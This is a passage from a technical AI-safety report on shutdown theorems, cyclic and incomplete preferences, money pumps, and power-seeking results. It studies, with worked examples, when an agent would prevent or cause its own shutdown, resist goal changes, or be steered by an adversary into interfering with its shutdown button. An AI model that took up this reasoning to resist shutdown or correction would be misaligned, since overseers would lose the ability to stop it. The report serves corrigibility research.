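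Agents of both kinds can also have a reason to set up resistance in advance. In Thornley's example, a coin toss will decide whether the agent's later work is worth $3 or nothing. If it is worth $3, there is an 80% chance that the agent will be shut down before doing the work. If it is worth nothing, there is no such risk. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will cut the 80% chance to 20%.

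If the robot costs nothing, a neutral agent builds it, and so does the SSB agent, with a score of 0.45. If the robot costs $1, neither the SSB agent nor an agent that follows Thornley's stronger principle, Neutrality+, builds it.

One weakness specific to the SSB agent is that its scores shrink as the actions come closer to determining when shutdown happens. If Allow makes early shutdown 99% likely, Resist makes it 1% likely, and Resist yields one fewer paperclip whether shutdown is early or late, Allow scores only 0.0198. An agent that always follows the sign of the score would still choose Allow, but one that makes more mistakes when it is close to indifferent, as people do, might resist almost half the time.

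### The strict cycle it brings

The larger problem is that the SSB agent's preferences among lotteries can form a strict cycle. Consider three lotteries, with values chosen for illustration:

| Lottery | Chance of the short length | Value if short | Value if long |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0 | 12 |
| Z | 0.1 | 100 | 0 |

The scores are:

- φ(X, Y) = 0.45 × 10 − 0.05 × 12 = 3.9
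- φ(Y, Z) = 0.45 × 12 − 0.05 × 100 = 0.4
- φ(Z, X) = 0.09 × 90 + 0.09 × 0 = 8.1

The agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The cycle arises because the weight on each length depends on which two lotteries the agent is comparing. The short length has nine times as much weight as the long one when the agent compares X and Y, but a ninth as much as the long one when it compares Y and Z.

If every available action gives the agent the same chance of running for each length of time, the weights stay fixed and no cycle can occur. So this agent can have cyclic preferences only when its actions affect how long it will run, which is when its preferences matter for shutdown.

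Swapping the two lengths turns the example into a shutdown problem. Adding 12 to every value for the long length makes the numbers more natural without changing any scores, because the scores depend only on differences between values for the same length.

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Facts if early | Facts if late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 22 |
| Switch to another project | 50% | 12 | 12 |
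| Allow | 90% | 0 | 112 |

If the agent can only resist or allow shutdown, it allows shutdown, with a score of 8.1. If it can also switch projects, its preferences form a cycle. It prefers resisting to switching, switching to allowing shutdown, and allowing shutdown to resisting. Maximality forbids choosing an action when the agent prefers another available one, so it rules out all three. The agent therefore cannot satisfy maximality, and the argument that it never resists fails.

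The action it takes instead depends on its rule for choosing. If it compares the actions in sequence and considers Resist last, it resists. If it chooses by a maximal lottery, it resists about 3% of the time, switches 65% of the time and allows shutdown 31% of the time. A preference for Allow over Resist, no matter how strong, no longer guarantees that the agent will leave the button alone.

This cycle comes from the SSB formula, not from intransitive indifference. An agent could instead rank lotteries that cover the same lengths by adding up their values at each length, and be indifferent between all other pairs. Its preferences would be complete and intransitive but contain no strict cycle. In the example, it would choose Allow.

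### Where POST needs acyclic and transitive preferences

POST concerns trajectories, and Thornley extends it to lotteries using three conditions. Negative Dominance requires that an agent prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible trajectory of the first to some possible trajectory of the second. Acyclicity rules out cycles of strict preference. Non-Arbitrariness requires, roughly, that if an agent has any preference between lotteries whose lengths partly overlap, it also has a preference in the clearest cases, where one lottery is very likely to turn out better and never turns out worse.

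With these conditions, Thornley proves that a POST-agent has preferences only between lotteries that cover exactly the same lengths. For lotteries that have no length in common, POST and Negative Dominance are enough. Where the lengths partly overlap, the proof uses six options, each with three equally likely results:

| Option | First result | Second result | Third result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
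| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

Each option is better than the next in two of the three columns, as F is to A, and in the other column the lengths differ. If the agent preferred A to B for this reason, it would also have to prefer B to C, and so on until it preferred F to A. Acyclicity rules out such a cycle, so the agent can't have any of these preferences. The SSB agent has all of them, with a score of 2/3 or 4/9 for each.

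Yet Neutrality does not depend on this part of the proof. Thornley derives it by dividing each lottery into parts, one for each length, and the derivation requires that the agent lack a preference between the parts of a lottery. POST and Negative Dominance already ensure this, because no two parts of a lottery have the same length. The SSB agent, for example, violates Acyclicity but still satisfies Neutrality.

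Acyclicity matters for safety later, when the agent has to choose from a set of options. If its preferences are acyclic, any finite set contains at least one option that it does not rank below any other, so Maximality can apply. An agent with strict cycles may face a set with no such option. POST's intended guarantee then fails, even if the agent would allow shutdown in every choice between two actions.

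Thornley uses Full Transitivity for a different purpose, to derive Neutrality+. Under Neutrality+, the agent adds up its expected utility at each length and ignores how likely each length is. Such an agent acts as if it could not affect when shutdown happens, even if it knows that it can. Developers can set how much each length counts by training the agent to be indifferent between suitable coin tosses.

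The choice between earning $1 now and investing for $3 shows how the proof works. Each option is a pair of values, the first if shutdown comes early and the second if it comes late. Investing is (0, 3) and earning now is (1, 1). In this example, a dollar counts equally whether shutdown comes early or late.

1. By Neutrality, the agent prefers (0, 3) to (0, 2.8).
2. It is indifferent between (0, 2.8) and (1.4, 1.4), where both lengths are equally likely, because the gain at one length equals the loss at the other.
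3. By Neutrality, it prefers (1.4, 1.4) to (1, 1).
4. By PI and then PP, it prefers (0, 3) to (1, 1), so it invests.

When the proof moves value between lengths in several small steps, it also uses II, which fails for an agent like Luce's coffee drinker.

Without Transitivity, a neutral agent might therefore fail to invest, but Neutrality would still stop it from giving anything up to avoid shutdown. This would reduce the agent's usefulness more than its safety. An agent with intransitive indifference between lengths can avoid even this loss, because the proof compares only lotteries that cover the same lengths, and the agent's preferences among those lotteries can be fully transitive.

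### Would competent agents meet these conditions?

Thornley expects capable agents to satisfy Acyclicity because an agent that violated it would choose in a circle, and developers could probably train the agent not to. Transitivity also seems to be a prerequisite for pursuing goals competently. Thornley describes how training might lead agents to satisfy the condition about costly shifts. A coffee-fetching agent has no reason to prefer one of two identical cups, and its user doesn't mind which it brings. Bribing the barista to make one cup more likely would waste the user's money, so training would discourage it.

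The coffee example is persuasive because the mistake shows up in ordinary work, where the SSB agent's cycles may not appear. The agent invests sensibly, prefers better results at every length, and has no cycles when its actions leave the chances of shutdown unchanged. A developer could train it on thousands of such tasks without putting any pressure on its preferences to change. To remove the cycles, training would have to include choices among three or more actions that affect the chances of shutdown in different ways. Developers can construct such choices, as the examples above show, but rewarding good performance on everyday tasks would not produce them.

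Human behaviour also suggests that competent agents can have some cyclic preferences, since a shortcut of the kind Tversky described can persist for a long time if its failures are rare or do little harm. This weakens the inference from general competence to Acyclicity in every choice, but it does not show that capable artificial agents will have cyclic preferences in choices that affect shutdown.

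Thornley's expectation also counts against any plan to use strict cycles as a safety measure. If training for competence removes cycles, the protection disappears as the agent improves. Any cycles that survive can undermine Maximality, and with it the case for POST. Intransitive indifference between lengths avoids both problems because it requires no strict cycle, and a developer can train it the same way as a preferential gap.

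## Whether a cyclic agent can be exploited or will repair itself

Someone who controls which trades are available, and in what order, can take resources from an agent with strictly cyclic preferences, even if the agent foresees every trade. It is less certain that a capable agent would respond by removing its cycles. Doing so would also remove any protection they gave the shutdown button, but keeping them would let an adversary steer the agent as easily as an operator could.

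### The three-trade pump

Gustafsson opens with a university dean who has three contracts for a new professor. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank is worth a small loss of salary, but prefers C to A, because C pays so much more. The professor starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The professor then has A again but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades.

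To get from this story to the conclusion that cyclic preferences are irrational, Gustafsson needs several premises:

- **A price for every preference.** If an agent prefers X to Y, it would pay some amount, perhaps a tiny one, to get X instead of Y. Otherwise it could escape by refusing to pay for anything.
- **Backward induction.** The agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account now.
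- **Decision-Tree Separability.** What it is rational to choose at some point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there, and not on what it has already passed up.
- **Unexploitability.** It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- **No rational luck.** If some preferences would force an agent to be irrational in one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

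The argument also assumes that the series of offers is possible, that the agent knows about all of them in advance, and that its preferences stay the same throughout.

Unexploitability and the ban on rational luck are claims about what is rational. Someone who only wants to predict an artificial agent's behaviour can set them aside, but then needs evidence that the agent will reason and choose as the other premises describe. *There are no coherence theorems* notes that philosophers ask whether rational agents satisfy a condition such as transitivity, whereas people in AI safety often claim that sufficiently advanced agents will satisfy it. The post adds that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false.

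### Agents that see the pump coming

The dean's scheme fails against a professor who thinks ahead. The professor knows that accepting the second trade, for contract B, would lead to paying again to return to A, with $60 gone in total. The professor would rather stop at contract C with $20 gone, so they make the first trade and refuse the second, having paid once for a contract they prefer to the original.

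For some time this looked like a general defence. Wlodek Rabinowicz then published a pump in 2000 that works on agents with foresight. Gustafsson describes one in which the dean repeats any offer that the professor turns down, up to three offers in all. Suppose that only the final return to A costs money. The professor will accept the last offer whatever it is, which settles the earlier choices:

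- If the professor holds C at the second offer, accepting leads to B and then to A at a price. Refusing leads to B. The professor prefers A even at that price, so accepts.
- If the professor still holds A at the second offer, accepting leads to C and then to B. Refusing leads to C. The professor prefers B, so accepts.
- At the first offer, accepting therefore leads to A at a price, and refusing leads to B. The professor accepts, and goes on to accept all three.

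Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, criticize pumps of this kind for assuming that the agent would choose rationally, and trust itself to keep doing so, even at points it could reach only by making a mistake. An agent that has just made a mistake might reasonably expect to make more. The problem disappears if every choice that backward induction recommends ends the dealings at once.

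Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump has this form. In a version with illustrative prices, an agent starts with A and would pay up to $5 to get any option it prefers. The dealings end once it accepts an offer.

| Offer | What the agent gets if it accepts | What happens if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | A, for $3 | It receives the second offer |
| Second | B, for $2 | It receives the third offer |
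| Third | C, for $1 | It keeps A for free |

At the third offer, the agent would take C for $1 over A. At the second offer, it would therefore choose B for $2 over C for $1. So at the first offer, it chooses A for $3 over B for $2, and pays $3 for something it already had. A longer series of offers that goes round the cycle many times can raise the first price much further, and Gustafsson raises it past $1,000,000.

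This argument needs no assumption about what the agent does after a mistake. If the agent could reach the third offer without making a mistake, it would still be rational there and would take C. But it should have foreseen this and accepted B at the second offer, so refusing B was a mistake. The same reasoning shows that it cannot reach the second offer without a mistake either, so it must accept the first.

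A more cautious agent might avoid any path that could end in an outcome it would reject if choosing among all the outcomes at once. It would reject A for $3, for example, because A for free is better. Gustafsson calls this policy self-regulation and answers it with another pump. The agent holds a ticket that gives it an equal chance of A, B and C. The exploiter offers to go away for $1. If the agent doesn't pay, the exploiter will wait for the draw and then offer to swap A for C, B for A, or C for B, for $2. The agent would accept any of these swaps, which would leave it with an equal chance of A, B and C, less $2, so it pays the $1. Self-regulation cannot help, because the agent would reject both of the outcomes it can reach in favour of keeping the ticket and paying nothing.

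Randomising does not protect an agent that settles three-way cycles by choosing each option a third of the time, as the theory of maximal lotteries recommends, because the agent is in the same position as the holder of this ticket.

### Agents that care about their past trades

Perhaps the agent can avoid exploitation by caring about how it got where it is. It prefers A to B, but it might prefer B to paying for A when it could have kept A for free. Gustafsson replies that this preference is irrational because the lost chance to have A for free is a sunk cost, which gives the agent no reason to turn down something it would otherwise want.

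A developer need not accept this verdict. An artificial agent can have preferences about its own history, and in the framework of the shutdown theorems a trajectory already includes every action the agent has taken. So an agent that pays to go round in a circle does not necessarily have cyclic preferences. It might pay to move its work to one data centre every morning and to another every evening because each has cheaper electricity at that time of day. It returns to its starting point each day with less money, but each move gets it what it wanted at the time.

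However, this defence changes the agent's preferences. If "A, after paying" is a different option from "A", and the agent's preferences among these more detailed options contain no cycle, then the shutdown theorems apply to it. If a cycle remains among the detailed options, and the agent doesn't mind the trades an exploiter proposes, the money pump still works.

### Pumps that nobody offers

An agent will rarely meet an exploiter, such as the dean, who knows its preferences in detail. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant because whether an agent is rational should not depend on the situations it happens to meet. Gustafsson writes that the money-pump argument is not meant to show that acyclic preferences are useful or that cyclic ones are likely to have bad effects.

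That is a large concession for engineering purposes. An agent with one obscure cycle might never meet anyone who could exploit it. It might recognise and avoid most money pumps, and its occasional losses might be trivial compared with what it earns. Evidence of this kind would not show that the cycle is rational, but it would remove much of the practical pressure to get rid of it.

Artificial agents are nonetheless easier to exploit than professors. Someone looking for an agent's cycles could give it the same comparison thousands of times, using a private copy so that the original would have no memory of it. If a company runs many copies of one model, a money pump that works on one will probably work on the others. The cycles that matter here also concern shutdown, and people with something to gain would look there first.

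### Sticking to a plan

The main remaining defence is resolute choice, in which an agent makes a plan and keeps to it even when it would otherwise choose differently. In the Upfront Money Pump, a resolute agent plans to refuse all three offers, does so, and keeps A. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how an agent might choose resolutely and objects to each.

| Approach | How the agent keeps to its plan | Gustafsson's objection |
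|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | It follows the plan even though it prefers to depart from it. | Choosing against one's own overall preference is irrational. |
| Revision | It changes its preferences so that it prefers to follow the plan. | If it needs new preferences to escape, the old ones were at fault. |
| Constraint | It becomes unable to depart from the plan. | This adds an option that the original pump does not contain, and the exploiter can make that option expensive. |
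| Second-order | It keeps its preferences but also has a preference for being steadfast, which outweighs them. | A wish to be steadfast belongs among its ordinary preferences. |
| Fine-grained | It counts keeping to the plan as part of the outcome. | The bare fact of having made a plan is no reason to follow it. |
| Conservative | It follows the plan unless it prefers to depart from it. | It does not stop the Upfront Money Pump. |

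The conservative approach fails for cyclic agents, but it is all that an agent with preferential gaps needs. Suppose such an agent has a plan that would give it a long trajectory with 5 facts. Before it starts, it can swap this for a short trajectory with 2 facts, and then swap that for a long trajectory with 4. It has no preference at either swap. If it chooses at random both times, it ends up with 4 facts a quarter of the time, although it could have had 5. It can prevent this by never taking an option that is worse than one it has given up. After the first swap, it turns down the trajectory with 4 facts because it gave up one with 5. This rule never makes it act against a strict preference, since it has no preference between 4 facts in a long trajectory and 2 in a short one.

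An agent with intransitive indifference between lengths makes the same choices, so the same rule protects it without loss. This depends on the indifference being robust. If any slight improvement or worsening would turn indifference into a preference, an exploiter can create a strict cycle. For example, an agent might prefer A to B but be indifferent between C and each of them. The exploiter can make A slightly worse, so that the agent prefers C to it, and B slightly better, so that the agent prefers it to C. If both changes are small enough, the agent still prefers the worsened A to the improved B, which completes the cycle.

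When preferences form a strict cycle, the rule can require an agent to act against a strict preference. After swapping A for C, the professor must refuse B because it is worse than the A already given up, even though the professor prefers B to C. No other rule avoids this problem. To keep A without paying in the Upfront Money Pump, the agent must refuse C at the third offer even though it prefers C to A.

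In an online exchange about artificial agents, Gustafsson also rejects the milder rule, identifying it as the conservative approach and objecting that it gives up Decision-Tree Separability. Gustafsson adds that the wish to avoid pumps cannot justify the rule by itself, since an agent could avoid the same pumps by completing its preferences.

Thornley answers that, for building agents, what matters is whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it, which it plainly can, and whether developers can train it to do so. Whether resolute choice is irrational in this sense, he adds, matters little. This answer is convincing for gaps. It also shows that a resolute cyclic agent is possible, since a developer could train an agent to follow its plans even when it prefers to depart from them, or write software that blocks any departure.

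Such an agent would still have cyclic preferences, though. Partway through the dean's trades, it would reliably keep B instead of paying to return to A, but if offered the same two options with no history, it would reliably pay for A. No single utility function fits both choices, and any choice the agent faces without a plan exposes the cycle again. The agent must also choose a plan. Planning rules out paying to end up with A, because having A for free is better, but it leaves A, B and C, and for each of these, the agent prefers one of the other two.

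Being resolute does not protect a shutdown button either. An agent that plans ahead for a shutdown-influencing state can compare a plan to choose Prevent with a plan to choose Leave. If it prefers staying on, then by Better Chances it prefers the plan to choose Prevent, and sticking to that plan makes its interference more reliable. A developer could instead train the agent to plan on leaving the button alone and to follow that plan regardless. That might work, but it would work just as well for an agent with transitive preferences.

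### Whether the agent would remove its own cycles

An agent that expects to face a money pump has a reason to change its preferences. Suppose the agent that pays $3 for A in the Upfront Money Pump can pay $1 before the offers begin to reverse its preference for C over A. It would then rank A above B and B above C, refuse every offer, and keep A for a total of $1. By its present preferences, this is better than paying $3 for A, so it makes the change.

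Thornley discusses this argument as it applies to incomplete preferences, and cites the computer scientist Steve Omohundro for a version in which an agent that notices it is open to money pumps will complete its preferences to guard against them. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) describe a different pressure that requires no exploiter. Someone who must choose from all the members of a cycle will freeze, which may lead them to re-evaluate their preferences and remove the cycle.

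The agent can also have a reason to resist the change. If it expects only a single choice between A and C, the change would make it choose wrongly by its present preferences. This is a familiar argument about goals. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (Raemon, 2025) reproduces a passage from the online resources for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about an agent that wants as many titanium cubes as possible. That agent would not let anyone give it a different goal, because then there would be fewer cubes. A cyclic agent has a similar reason to protect each of its preferences, and will give one up only if it expects to lose more by keeping the cycle than by changing.

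Training could remove cycles even if the agent had no wish to remove them. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* calls corrigibility "anti-natural", meaning that it runs against the kind of thinking that makes an agent capable. An agent that solves hard problems by finding ways around obstacles will use the same habits of thought to get around a restraint. The text allows that developers could carve out special situations in which the agent suspends its usual problem-solving, but predicts that such exceptions would be fragile. It discusses corrigibility in general, but a cycle installed to keep an agent away from its shutdown button would be one of these exceptions. Ordinary training for consistent choices would work against the cycle, which fits the finding that stronger language models tend to show fewer cycles.

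One reply is that developers only need agents to be very capable and to survive the selection they go through. This is a weaker requirement than invulnerability to every money pump, which nobody needs or should want. Complete preferences could even be dangerous. If someone asks an agent to build a website, it is better for the agent to have no preferences about how a distant war ends.

This reply succeeds for preferential gaps. An agent with gaps can avoid pumps without turning down anything it prefers, so it has no reason of its own to fill the gaps, and people have a reason to want them left open. Neither point carries over to strict cycles. Every defence that leaves a cycle in place makes the agent refuse something it prefers, so a cyclic agent that expects pumps has a reason to change. A cycle also doesn't narrow the agent's interests, since the agent has a definite preference in each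 comparison. The reply shows at most that harmless cycles may last. Whether developers could or should keep agents from removing harmful ones is an empirical question.

### What a repaired agent would do about shutdown

Repair need not make an agent safer. The following cases are original illustrations.

Consider again the fact-finder that prefers staying on for 6 facts to staying on for 4, staying on for 4 to shutting down with 5, and shutting down with 5 to staying on for 6. A useful agent will keep the first of these preferences, so the repair has to change how it compares staying on with shutting down:

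- If it reverses its preference for shutting down with 5 facts over staying on for 6, it ranks both long trajectories above the short one, and it has a reason to prevent shutdown whether its prospects are good or poor.
- If it reverses its preference for staying on for 4 facts over shutting down with 5, it ranks the short trajectory above both long ones, and it always has a reason to cause shutdown.
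- If it becomes indifferent in both comparisons, it has intransitive indifference and no reason to do either.

An agent can end the cycle by reversing just one preference. If it changes as little as possible, it will therefore interfere with the button more consistently than before, rather than develop the indifference that would keep it from interfering.

The agent's preferences may not determine which repair it makes. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and can choose which of the three to put at the top of its new ranking. If it expects to choose among all three afterwards, choosing a ranking amounts to choosing A, B or C, and it faces the same cycle again. The outcome could depend on which repair it considers last, or on who suggests a repair.

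A natural rule for repairing the cycle would be to give up its weakest preference. For the SSB agent that could resist shutdown, switch projects or allow shutdown, the weakest preference was for switching over allowing, and reversing it ranks allowing shutdown first. If the preferences had different strengths, the same rule could rank resisting shutdown first.

### Steering an agent through its cycle

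If a cycle survives, an operator might hope to use it to control the agent. For example, the earlier agent that ignores small differences in its chance of survival prefers leaving its button alone (with an output of 12) to light interference (11), light interference to heavy interference (10), and heavy interference to leaving the button alone. The calculations below are original.

Suppose someone offers this agent changes of plan in exchange for half a unit of output each, and the agent judges each trade in isolation. It starts out leaving the button alone. It gives up half a unit to switch to heavy interference, which leaves it with an output of 9.5 but a much better chance of survival. It then trades for light interference, with an output of 10, and trades again to leave the button alone, with an output of 10.5. It is back at its original plan and has lost 1.5 units. The person offering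 the trades can stop at any point. An operator would stop when the agent was leaving the button alone, and an adversary would stop at heavy interference.

So the last person to make an offer decides what the agent does. An operator could use this only by preventing anyone else from making a later offer.

The control also changes direction if the agent starts to think ahead. Suppose the agent holds one of the three plans and receives an offer of each of the others in turn, with no charge and no way back to a plan it has given up. What it ends up doing depends on which plan comes last and on whether it foresees that offer:

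| Last plan on offer | Agent that judges each offer in isolation | Agent that thinks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy interference | Heavy interference | Light interference |
| Light interference | Light interference | Leave |
| Leave | Leave | Heavy interference |

The bottom row is the one an operator would choose. Suppose the agent begins with light interference, and the operator will offer heavy interference and then Leave. An agent that judges each offer in isolation refuses heavy interference and then accepts Leave. An agent that thinks ahead sees that if it keeps light interference, it will later swap it for Leave, but if it takes heavy interference now, it will later refuse Leave. It prefers heavy interference to Leave, so it accepts heavy interference, even though it likes that less than light interference. The forum post *a confusion about preference orderings* makes the general point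 that an agent capable of a little planning will sometimes move to an option it likes less because of what it can reach from there.

An operator could therefore test the procedure on an agent that does not plan, find that it works every time, and then get heavy interference from a later version that has the same preferences but does plan. A resolute agent, by contrast, would settle on a plan at the outset, so the order of the offers would no longer affect its choices.

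The agent can also be steered by changing its prospects. The fact-finder causes its own shutdown when its prospects are good and prevents it when they are poor. An operator could therefore stop it by giving it more promising work, and an adversary could keep it running by spoiling that work. But this kind of control doesn't depend on cyclic preferences. An agent that simply wants as many facts as possible also switches between preventing and causing shutdown as its prospects change, but in the opposite direction. With the cyclic agent, the tactic is awkward in an emergency because the operator would have to improve the agent's prospects before it would cooperate. An agent that learned of the tactic might also stop believing good news.

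To steer the agent by the order of offers, the operator must also know its cycle and how far ahead it looks, decide which options it considers and when, and prevent anyone else from making it offers. An operator with that much control could usually remove the options that interfere with the button.

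## How much small-scale intransitivity the shutdown argument tolerates

Transitivity covers all lotteries, so an agent with even one inconsistent triple of preferences violates it, and the shutdown theorems strictly no longer apply to that agent. But each proof uses only a few lotteries, and its conclusion still follows if Transitivity holds among those. For example, an agent with cyclic preferences about typefaces will still choose Prevent if it prefers staying on to shutting down.

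### Counting the triples in the First Theorem

The following count is original working, based on the proof in Thornley's appendix. Suppose an agent prefers U(Prevent) to P(Prevent). To rank Prevent above Leave, the proof applies Transitivity to three triples:

- U(Prevent), P(Prevent) and P(Leave)
- U(Leave), U(Prevent) and P(Leave)
- Prevent, Leave, and the gamble that Leave would be if the chance of a press were only f

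To rank Prevent above Cause, it uses three more:

- U(Prevent), P(Prevent) and P(Cause)
- U(Cause), U(Prevent) and P(Cause)
- Prevent, Cause, and the gamble that Cause would be if the chance of a press were only f

If each of the six triples failed 2% of the time, the chance of at least one failing would be no more than 12%, however the failures were related. It would be 11.4% if the failures were independent and 2% if all six triples always failed together.

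A shorter proof uses only two triples. Suppose an agent prefers U(Prevent) to P(Prevent). By Better Chances, it also prefers Prevent to a gamble between the same two lotteries with the higher chance g of a press. The agent is indifferent between that gamble and Leave because they differ only in the button action, so by PI it prefers Prevent to Leave. The second triple gives the same result for Cause. With a 2% failure rate, the agent would therefore prefer Prevent to both alternatives at least 96% of the time.

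Occasional failures would do little to protect the button, even at the higher rate. If the agent left the button alone in 12% of shutdown-influencing states, independently each time, it would do so three times in a row only about 0.2% of the time.

### Why failures cluster

These bounds depend on the assumption that the triples used in the proof fail at the average rate. An agent with 100 options has 161,700 triples, so a 2% failure rate means 3,234 failures. These could include every triple that matters for shutdown or none of them.

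Inconsistencies in real models' choices have a pattern. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven language models to choose between pairs of options in four tasks. They tested whether a single ranking plus independent random noise could explain the choices. If it could, a model that usually chose X over Y and Y over Z would choose X over Z at least as often as it made either of the other two choices. The models violated this condition too often for noise to explain, even with the wording and order of the options held fixed. For example, in a task about whom a runaway car should sacrifice, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

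Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several transitive rankings often predicted the choices better. A mixture does not explain every case, since in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task the fitted mixture put almost all its weight on one ranking. Some inconsistencies may also come from how researchers present the options. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found that several models strongly favoured one position in the list.

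An agent with a mixture of transitive rankings would still interfere with its shutdown button. Suppose that it adopts one ranking at the start of each task and keeps it throughout. In two-thirds of tasks it ranks staying on above shutting down, and in the rest it does the reverse. Each ranking is transitive, so the First Theorem applies to each. The agent's choices would look inconsistent across tasks, but it would choose Prevent under the first ranking and Cause under the second, and never Leave.

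The triples in the First Theorem are also unusual because each contains lotteries that differ only in what the agent did to the button. An agent that ignores this difference satisfies transitivity on all of them, while an agent with a hidden aversion to interference might violate it on several at once. A failure rate measured on jokes or city populations is therefore a poor guide to how often either agent would violate transitivity on these triples.

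### A threshold agent

The Second Theorem also tolerates mild intransitivity, as another original example shows. The example gives Thornley's fact-finder six short and six long trajectories that yield from 0 to 5 facts. Among trajectories of the same length, the agent always prefers more facts. Between trajectories of different lengths, it notices only differences of 2 facts or more, and then prefers the trajectory with more facts.

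This agent has intransitive indifference but no strict cycles, because every strict preference is for more facts over fewer.

Of the 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory, 6 have equal numbers of facts and 10 differ by one. The agent lacks a preference in these 16 pairs and has one in the other 20. Raising the threshold removes more preferences:

| Smallest difference noticed between lengths | Pairs without a preference | Pairs with a preference | Triples that violate Transitivity (of 220) |
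|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 20 | 28 |
| 3 | 24 | 12 | 76 |
| 4 | 30 | 6 | 124 |
| 5 | 34 | 2 | 160 |
| 6 | 36 | 0 | 180 |

Only a threshold above 5, the largest possible difference, removes the preference from all 36 pairs.

A test that looks for cycles would miss many violations of Transitivity. If the test forces the agent to choose, and the agent chooses at random where it has no preference, each violating triple produces an apparent cycle a quarter of the time. On average, about 3% of all triples would look cyclic with a threshold of 2, and about 20% with a threshold of 6. So an agent could show a low rate of apparent cycles and still have a preference about shutdown in most pairs.

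The agent's remaining preferences may all favour staying on. If facts can only accumulate, staying on can never leave the agent with fewer facts than shutting down, so a button can offer only 21 of the 36 pairs. With a threshold of 2, the agent lacks a preference in 11 of them and prefers to stay on in the other 10.

A fixed threshold also matters less for an agent that distinguishes more grades of success. With n grades at each length and a threshold of t, the agent has a preference in (n − t)(n − t + 1) of the n² pairs. For 100 grades and a threshold of 2, that is 9,702 of 10,000. Even with a threshold of 30, the agent has a preference in about half the pairs.

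Mild intransitivity of this kind therefore removes small incentives to interfere with shutdown but leaves the large ones. If the most dangerous agents are those with the most to gain from staying on, the incentives it leaves are the ones that matter most for safety. It could still help when people urgently want to stop an agent that has little to gain by continuing, since a small gain for the agent can come with great harm to others.

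### When small stakes still matter

How well the threshold keeps the agent from interfering with the button depends on how the agent applies it to gambles. If the agent satisfies Better Chances, it interferes whenever it notices a difference in outcomes. It might instead compare the expected number of facts and ignore differences below 2. Suppose Prevent raises the chance of staying on from 50% to 90%. If staying on would bring 4 more facts, the expected gain is 1.6, and the agent ignores it. If staying on would bring 50 more, the expected gain is 20, and the agent chooses Prevent.

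This second agent is harder to tempt, but it also ignores small losses. If it would lose one fact and gain nothing by interfering, it might still interfere at random. Agents that satisfy Neutrality, the principle Thornley derives for POST-agents, would avoid even a loss this small.

Small gains can also add up. Suppose that people might switch the agent off early on each of 50 days and restart it the next morning, and that running to the end of a day brings one extra fact. On any single day, Prevent brings an expected gain of 0.4 facts, which the agent ignores. But if it compares always choosing Prevent with always choosing Leave, the expected gain is 20 facts, so it prefers to interfere every day. Ignoring small gains therefore prevents interference only if the agent considers each day separately, and a capable planner has reasons to compare whole policies instead.

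Repetition matters even if the agent never combines its choices. If it lacks a preference and happens to choose Prevent 1% of the time, it has about a 39% chance of interfering at least once in 50 days. One success could be enough if it permanently disables the button.

### Results that do not assume transitivity

Some arguments for expecting agents to avoid shutdown do not assume transitivity. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) considers changing an agent's goal by swapping the values of different outcomes. It shows that under many decision rules, most of the resulting goals lead the agent to keep its options open.

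In their example, Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have values 10, 5 and 0, in some order. A fruit has the highest value in four of the six possible assignments, so an agent that picks the highest-valued outcome survives under those four.

The general result concerns two sets of outcomes, A and B, which here could be shutting down and staying on. Let θ be the setting that determines the agent's goal, and let p(A | θ) be the chance that the agent chooses an outcome in A. The agent's decision rule is retargetable from A to B if there is a swap φ such that:

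if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(B | φ·θ) > p(A | φ·θ)

A single swap turns every goal that favours A into one that favours B. Different goals remain different after the swap, so at least as many versions of any goal favour B as favour A. If n such swaps never turn different goals into the same goal, at least n times as many versions favour B.

This argument doesn't require the agent to be rational. The tendency also appears in agents that choose the worst outcome, pick at random among outcomes that are good enough, or choose entirely at random. One exception is a "stubborn" rule that always chooses death, because changing the agent's goal doesn't change its choice.

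### Applying the result to cyclic preferences

Most of Turner and Tadepalli's examples give each outcome a value, so the underlying ranking is transitive. But one of their lemmas is more general. It requires that swapping outcomes in the goal swaps the agent's choices in the same way, that every swapped goal is possible, and that B contains the required number of copies of A. The following check, which is original to this report, shows that cyclic preferences can meet these conditions.

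Suppose the agent's goal is a list of strict preferences, one for each pair of Pac-Man's three outcomes. Six of the eight possible lists are transitive rankings, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. Suppose also that the agent chooses its top outcome if it has one and otherwise chooses each outcome a third of the time. Four of the rankings then lead to survival and two to death, while with either cycle the agent survives two-thirds of the time. So survival is more likely than death under six of the eight lists, including both cycles.

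If a rule treats all outcomes alike, then each outcome has the same chance of being chosen when we average over every way of swapping them. So with one way to shut down and two ways to stay on, the average chance of staying on is two-thirds, whether the preferences are transitive or cyclic.

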